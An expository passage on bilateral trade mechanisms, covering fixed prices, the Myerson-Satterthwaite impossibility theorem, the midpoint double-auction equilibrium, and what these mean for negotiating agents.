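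### What no set of rules can guarantee

The closest equivalent in a sale between one buyer and one seller is a price set by an outsider, which each side can only accept or refuse. If both care only about their own profit, the seller should accept any price above its floor and the buyer any price below its ceiling, whatever the other knows, so projection can't affect the outcome. But if the outsider sets the price at $1.50, a seller with a floor of $1.60 and a buyer with a ceiling of $2.00 will miss a deal worth 40 cents.

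More flexible rules can rescue some of these deals but not all of them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can do all of the following:

- produce a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does;
- leave each side expecting to do at least as well as if it had refused to take part;
- work without money from outside.

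The theorem assumes that each side knows only its own value, pursues its own profit and will misstate its value if that increases its profit. It also assumes that the two ranges of possible values overlap and that each value could fall anywhere in its range.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. If the buyer pays only the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's full value, each side gets the whole gain from the trade and has no reason to lie. But an outsider has to cover the difference, which averages 17 cents per negotiation, equal to the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would work.

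Without a subsidy, the best possible rules produce a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25 cents. Under one such set of rules, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks ⅔s + 25 cents and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + 8⅓ cents. If the rice is worth 40 cents to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the seller asks about 52 cents and the buyer offers about 48, so they miss a deal worth 20 cents.

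These rules capture 84% of the possible surplus, while a fixed price of 50 cents captures 75%. The fixed price is immune to projection, unlike the midpoint rule, where a seller's best asking price depends on what it expects the buyer to offer. Choosing the fixed price therefore gives up 9% of the possible surplus here, which is worthwhile only if projection would destroy more than that.

Negotiations can sometimes be made immune to the error without losing any worthwhile trades. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' rice trials, the seller's floor was never above $2.10 and the buyer's ceiling was never below it. The ranges don't overlap, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a fixed price of $2.10 would have suited every pair. But *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility returns when the parties trade several units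 or several kinds of goods, even if the aim is only to make every trade that suits both sides at fixed prices.

Even two unbiased, self-interested agents with evenly spread values would lose at least 16% of the surplus, so some failed deals are not mistakes. Agents built to state their limits honestly could do better than the theorem allows, but their users would then have a reason to give them false limits.
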